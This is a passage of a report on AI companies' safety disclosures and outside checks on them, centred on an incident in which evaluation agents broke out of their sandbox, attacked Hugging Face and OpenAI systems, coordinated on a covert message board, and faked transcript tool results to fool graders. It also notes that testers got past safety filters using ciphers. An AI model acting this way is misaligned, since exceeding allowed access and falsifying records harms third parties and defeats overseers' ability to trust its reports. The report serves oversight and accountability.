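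The other finding is that selective disclosure can destroy trust. If a developer shows only its most alarming evidence, its rival may stop believing what it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify it independently. This is difficult when the developer giving the warning is ahead, because the rival may not yet have a model capable enough to show the danger. The leading developer could let the rival, or an evaluator they both trust, run the test on the leading developer's model.

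Other models differ on whether a warning would slow the race if it were believed. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk is high relative to the extra profit from continuing, a company prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reads the paper as showing that a slowdown is possible if companies can see some of each other's work and trust each other to act rationally. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the question.

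*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) suggests why delay could be so harmful. In its model, two equally advanced companies both pause if their systems are only a little beyond what safety research can handle, but both race if their systems are far beyond it. A late warning could therefore come after the companies have lost their reason to pause.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. He argues that a catastrophe that would hurt both competitors equally cannot deter either of them, because each would suffer the same harm whether it races or waits. Even a smaller disaster would not stop the race. This result depends on his assumptions that the winner takes almost everything and that a company cannot reduce its own risk by waiting. If waiting persuades a rival to wait too, the risk falls and the catastrophe matters to the decision again.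 Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share its gains.

### Whether warnings are marketing

Griffin (2023), in *The real reason companies are warning that AI is as bad as nuclear war*, compared the 2023 extinction statement that AI executives signed to a "reverse marketing campaign". A product that might end the world must be very powerful, so the warning also advertises the product. Griffin thought the statement made the danger look natural, like a virus mutating, when it came from choices the companies were making. He still believed the danger was real.

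He also wrote that it was hard to see how the "prattle and babble" of a chatbot could destroy the world. That doubt was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker now that models have found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that AI companies have spent years issuing warnings while their business grew enormously. This is consistent with the theory that the warnings are marketing, but it is also what we would expect if the technology were both useful and dangerous.

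The marketing theory explains some warnings better than others. Security firms may want to buy a model if its developer announces that it can break into any browser, but nobody buys a model because its safeguard fails in one attempt out of twenty. A company that warned only to advertise would therefore say a lot about dangerous abilities and very little about weak safeguards or disobedient models. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to publish stress tests that make their safeguards look inadequate. OpenAI announced Astra's hacking ability itself, for example, but the bad news about GPT-6.1 Astra came from a newspaper. However, OpenAI also published a long account of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, even though this was poor advertising.

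Critics also suspect companies of seeking rules that would hurt smaller competitors. A law that costs $20 million a year to comply with would take 0.2% of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% from one that earns $100 million. A large company might willingly pay to have such a law passed. Whether the suspicion is justified depends on the law's terms, though. SB 53 gives large developers little advantage of this kind because its heaviest duties fall on them.

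### Telling a sincere warning from a self-serving one

A company's motive matters most when outsiders cannot see its evidence. A warning deserves more trust if:

- it costs the company something that an insincere company would be unwilling to give up
- outsiders can check the evidence
- the company acts as though it believes the warning, including after the news coverage has ended

A company's conduct is easiest to judge when it has promised something measurable. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on AI safety. Meyer cites reporting by the *New Yorker* that the team got only 1–2%. Although the pledge was specific, it took a journalist to find out how much the team had received.

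In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported him.

Anthropic had fairly little to lose from Amodei's call for a slowdown. The company would keep its position if everyone slowed down, and it could carry on as before if nobody did. The call carried some political risk, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said days earlier that America could not pause because China would not. But Bessent's opposition also made it less likely that anyone would hold Amodei to his proposal.

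An offer to pause if all competitors do the same can be sincere, even though it is easy to make. At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Amodei agreed that he would prefer that. A sincere company in *Racing to Ruin* would make the same offer, because stopping alone would only give its rival the lead.

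Outsiders can test released models and read published safety research. But Amodei's argument is about how fast the next models will improve, and the companies have the best evidence on that.

Anthropic's conduct has been mixed. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. The company evidently did not stop, since by November it had an unreleased model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis. But in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators inside the company, whatever its rivals did.

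Most of Amodei's call could also have come from a company that wanted credit for caution without slowing down. The commitment on evaluators is better evidence of sincerity, if the evaluators can publish unfavorable findings without Anthropic's permission.

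## How to check what a company has disclosed

Suppose the system card for the tester's model states only that its pathogen safeguard "performed well". A journalist can't see the test logs but can compare the claim with the company's other documents, the law and other people's findings.

### Comparing the claims with other records

He should first save a dated copy of each document, because companies edit their web pages. He can then do the following:

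1. Find the version of the company's safety framework that applied on the release date. List what it promised for a model this capable, and look for evidence that the company did each thing.
2. List what the law required the company to publish, and note anything missing or redacted.
3. Put the system card next to the one for the previous model. Look for tests that have disappeared, thresholds that have moved, and numbers that have turned into adjectives.
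4. Look for outside tests, and check whether the testers had the same version of the model with the same safeguards.
5. Return to the documents after any incident, and ask whether the earlier claims could have been true.

The journalist can start with the framework, in which the tester's company promised stronger safeguards at this level of capability. The company's system card should therefore name those safeguards and describe how the company tested them. If the card does neither, the journalist can ask the press office which safeguards the company added, and when.

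A reader can use the disclosures that Charnock and colleagues proposed as a checklist for models that a company uses internally. The list includes the model's scores on tests of whether it can tell that it is being evaluated. A company that leaves out some items may have nothing to hide, since the law doesn't require it to publish most of the list.

A company can have a good reason to drop a test. Charnock and colleagues note that RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test research and programming ability, may be getting too easy for the most capable models. A company that drops such a test can explain this and name a replacement. This explanation is less convincing when the test is of a safeguard, because people still need to know that the safeguard works.

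Outside tests can also miss failures if they include too few attempts. If the safeguard fails in 5% of attempts, as the tester's result suggests, an outsider who makes 20 attempts has a 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 36% chance of seeing no failures. She would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The journalist should ask how many attempts each side made before reporting that they disagree.

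Vague wording is easier to spot when a company describes the same event twice. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published two accounts of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should have". Only the second wording admits a mistake. A heading in the technical report also says that OpenAI ran such evaluations in a "secure environment", although the agents had broken out of it.

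Companies also revise their disclosures as they learn more. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, reports that OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and that Astra was not involved. The post argues that such changes are a problem only if a company makes them without saying so. A dated correction lets readers see what the company knew at each point.

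### What the scorecards measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored about 40 out of 100 on average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 58 in May 2024, but the researchers have since changed the indicators and the list of companies, so the drop alone is not evidence that companies became more secretive.

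The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which scored the companies' whistleblowing policies, also includes grades from outside experts for each company's overall safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade, a C+. Experts can recognise when a policy looks complete but would not work, which a checklist might miss. But their grades depend on judgment, so another panel might grade the same evidence differently.

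*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept eight commitments made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero in that study means the researchers found no public evidence. A company with excellent security could score zero because it had published nothing, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. A company could also score well by publishing a policy its staff ignore.

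It is hard to tell from any of the three scorecards how widely a company applies a safeguard. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI used software to check its models' reasoning for misbehaviour in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. But it was not running this software on the evaluations in which the agents attacked Hugging Face. A scorecard that gave OpenAI credit for monitoring its models would have been accurate, but it could still have misled readers about how safe the evaluations were.

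### A dispute over OpenAI's framework

SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding, so comparing the framework with the company's conduct can lead to a legal dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune reported that the group argued OpenAI's framework required any model at that level to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI had released the model without them.

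OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and planned to clarify it. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI's tests could rule out long-range autonomy.

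Anyone can read the framework and form a view of what it required, but a regulator would need the test results to judge whether the model could work autonomously for long periods. The regulator should also ask for records from before the release of how OpenAI's staff understood the rule. The company's defence is much stronger if they already read the rule the way OpenAI now does than if that reading first appeared when the safeguards were missing.

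The dispute also shows a weakness in SB 53. The law leaves developers to write most of their own rules, so it is harder to show that a company broke its promises if it promised little or promised vaguely. If courts always accepted a company's reading of an ambiguous promise, companies would have a reason to write ambiguous ones. If courts interpreted promises strictly, companies might promise less. Minimum standards in the law would reduce both problems, because a company could not weaken them by rewriting its framework.

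### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

Outsiders rarely get to investigate the same incident as the company responsible. METR and Redwood Research did so after the Hugging Face attack and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a particular software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some of the tasks appear impossible. Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for each other in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted for them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

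OpenAI and the investigators agree that an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack and that GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. They also agree that many agents recognised the attack was outside their task and continued anyway, and that agents who tried to cover up their cheating were mostly trying to fool automated graders, not people. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate investigations, because OpenAI supplied METR's data and used METR's findings in its own report.

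| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | Mainly to find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked |
| Did they falsify records? | No attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see | At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked tool results |
| How many tasks were impossible? | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) | The test's makers estimate 30–40% |
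| What did they break into? | 41 Hugging Face servers, four private code repositories and OpenAI's own systems, among others | Did not assess the full damage |
| What warnings did OpenAI miss? | Several, starting in May | Did not assess |
| Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have helped? | Yes, according to tests after the attack | Did not assess |

The two figures for impossible tasks may both be right. OpenAI counted tasks that no model had solved, while the test's makers estimated how many could not be solved with the intended flaw. A model might have solved some of those another way.

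#### Why the agents attacked

The disagreement about motive is more important. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents developed a cheat that let them work out the flag for any task in the test. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show how the scorer worked.

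OpenAI's scorer did not make this check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. OpenAI's shorter post describes this mistake and is closer to METR's account than the technical report is.

Why agents break into other companies affects what a developer should fix. If they want to steal answers, hiding the answers better might stop them. But if they want to find out how someone will judge them, they may attack anyone who holds that information, even when they already have the answers.

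#### Whether the agents falsified records

METR's finding about faked tool results seems to conflict with OpenAI's assurance about its logs. A transcript records each command an agent runs and its output, but some agents learned to interfere with this recording. In one test, the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST" as the output of a command that should have printed "REAL". Later techniques let an agent appear to run one command while running another.

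The fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no agent succeed in changing an earlier part of its transcript. OpenAI may have meant only that agents did not alter existing records, or it may have meant logs that METR did not have. A regulator could settle this by asking OpenAI which logs it meant and whether the 96 fakes appear in them. The answer matters because investigators will rely on such records after the next incident. Somewhat reassuringly, the agents did not seem interested in faking their reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read.

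#### What OpenAI disclosed about itself

OpenAI's own report is more damaging to the company on missed warnings than METR's, since METR had agreed not to examine OpenAI's response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the missed warnings described in OpenAI's report.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call team advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after Artifactory crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and restarted the cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

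The timeline in OpenAI's shorter post leaves out the 27 June alert. Someone who read only that post would miss what was perhaps the clearest chance to prevent the attack. Anyone checking a disclosure should therefore read the company's longest account, even if the company has also published a summary.

OpenAI's claims about its safeguards call for more caution. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI tested the system on an attack it had already studied, and during the investigation it had improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour. The monitors might do worse on a new attack. An outside evaluator could test this by inventing attacks without telling OpenAI what they are.

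### What access the investigators had

Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

Their data was worse on the first two visits, when they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Of 15 messages related to Hugging Face, they could initially trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

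OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set. This time they sampled 100 messages and matched 99 to agents in the data. On this third visit, they also learned that some agents had successfully faked tool results. They would have missed this finding, one of their most important, if they had accepted the first set of files as complete. Outside reviewers should ask how the company selected its records, and then test the answer.

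The investigation still had serious limits:

- OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.
- The investigators could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask for data.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.
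- The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

METR states at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is useful because readers can at least tell whether the reviewer thinks something important is missing.

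METR took no fee, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also disclosed that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who takes no money from a company can still depend on its goodwill for the next investigation.

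According to The Decoder, METR wants broader investigations that try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes address the cause. These could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts first.

### Other outside checks

| Check | What outsiders can see | Who controls access | Who pays | Who reads the findings |
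|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's investigation | Transcripts, raw reasoning, the message board, interviews | OpenAI | METR took no fee; OpenAI provided free use of its models | The public, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Evaluators under the EU Code of Practice | Can include a model's internal workings, raw reasoning and a helpful-only version | The company, under the Code's standards | The company has to provide adequate resources | The AI Office; the public sometimes gets a summary |
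| British and American government institutes | What companies agree to share, including unreleased versions of safeguards | The company | Taxpayers | The company and the government; the public sees what they publish |

The European standard for access is in some ways better than what METR had. Kodama and Chen explain that evaluators should have adequate access to assess a model's risks, which may include the model itself, its training data and earlier test results. But the Code limits access that would endanger the model's security, and companies and evaluators may disagree about when it would.

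Government institutes can find faults that a company has missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, unreleased versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways past the filters, including hiding requests in a cipher, and the companies used the results to strengthen them. This made the models safer, but helping a company fix its filters is different from telling the public whether its claims are true. Like METR, the institutes also depend on companies' goodwill for access.

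Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has agreed to accept, would work inside a company for an extended period. They could notice problems before an incident, whereas METR arrived at OpenAI more than two weeks after the attack. An embedded evaluator who had seen the alert of 27 June could have asked why the test was still running. But someone who works with a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions, so the agreement should let evaluators choose what to examine, speak to any employee and publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

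An audit can check whether a company followed its own rules across the whole organisation. An auditor could list every evaluation that OpenAI ran in June and check which ones had monitors. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues noted that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that would require annual outside audits. Illinois will require audits from 2028, at least a year after its other rules take effect.

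The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dropped its auditor would not break the law unless its safety framework promised an audit.

Congress may add further checks. Lau and colleagues report that the reworked FRONTIER Act would require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new bipartisan group of House members, also plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. The caucus could do this quickly, but it cannot compel a company to hand over its logs. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas, so it would probably be more useful if the company refused to cooperate.

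### Cost, secrecy and captured auditors

Companies object that outside reviews are expensive. METR's free credits would amount to 0.004% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 0.1% for one that takes in $400 million. The total burden was larger because OpenAI's researchers also spent time on the review during an emergency. A regulator could limit the burden by requiring full investigations only after serious incidents and checking a random sample of routine claims. Companies would not know in advance which claims the regulator would check, so they would have to be careful with all of them.

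Outsiders can check a company's disclosures without the company having to publish its secrets. OpenAI let outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and removed sensitive details only from the published report. Financial auditors also see secrets that they may not publish. But a company might use secrecy as an excuse to remove embarrassing facts, so someone outside the company should decide disputes about redactions. A regulator could read the full text and rule on each disputed passage by a short deadline, so that the company could not delay publication indefinitely.

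Auditors may also go easy on a company that chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit. These factories also cut their pollution.

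AI audits could copy most of this arrangement. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors. Random assignment would achieve less than it did in Gujarat, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and many of their staff know people at the companies. Repeating a test is also harder once the company has withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The regulator would have to require companies to keep the model and its logs so that a second team could check the first team's work.
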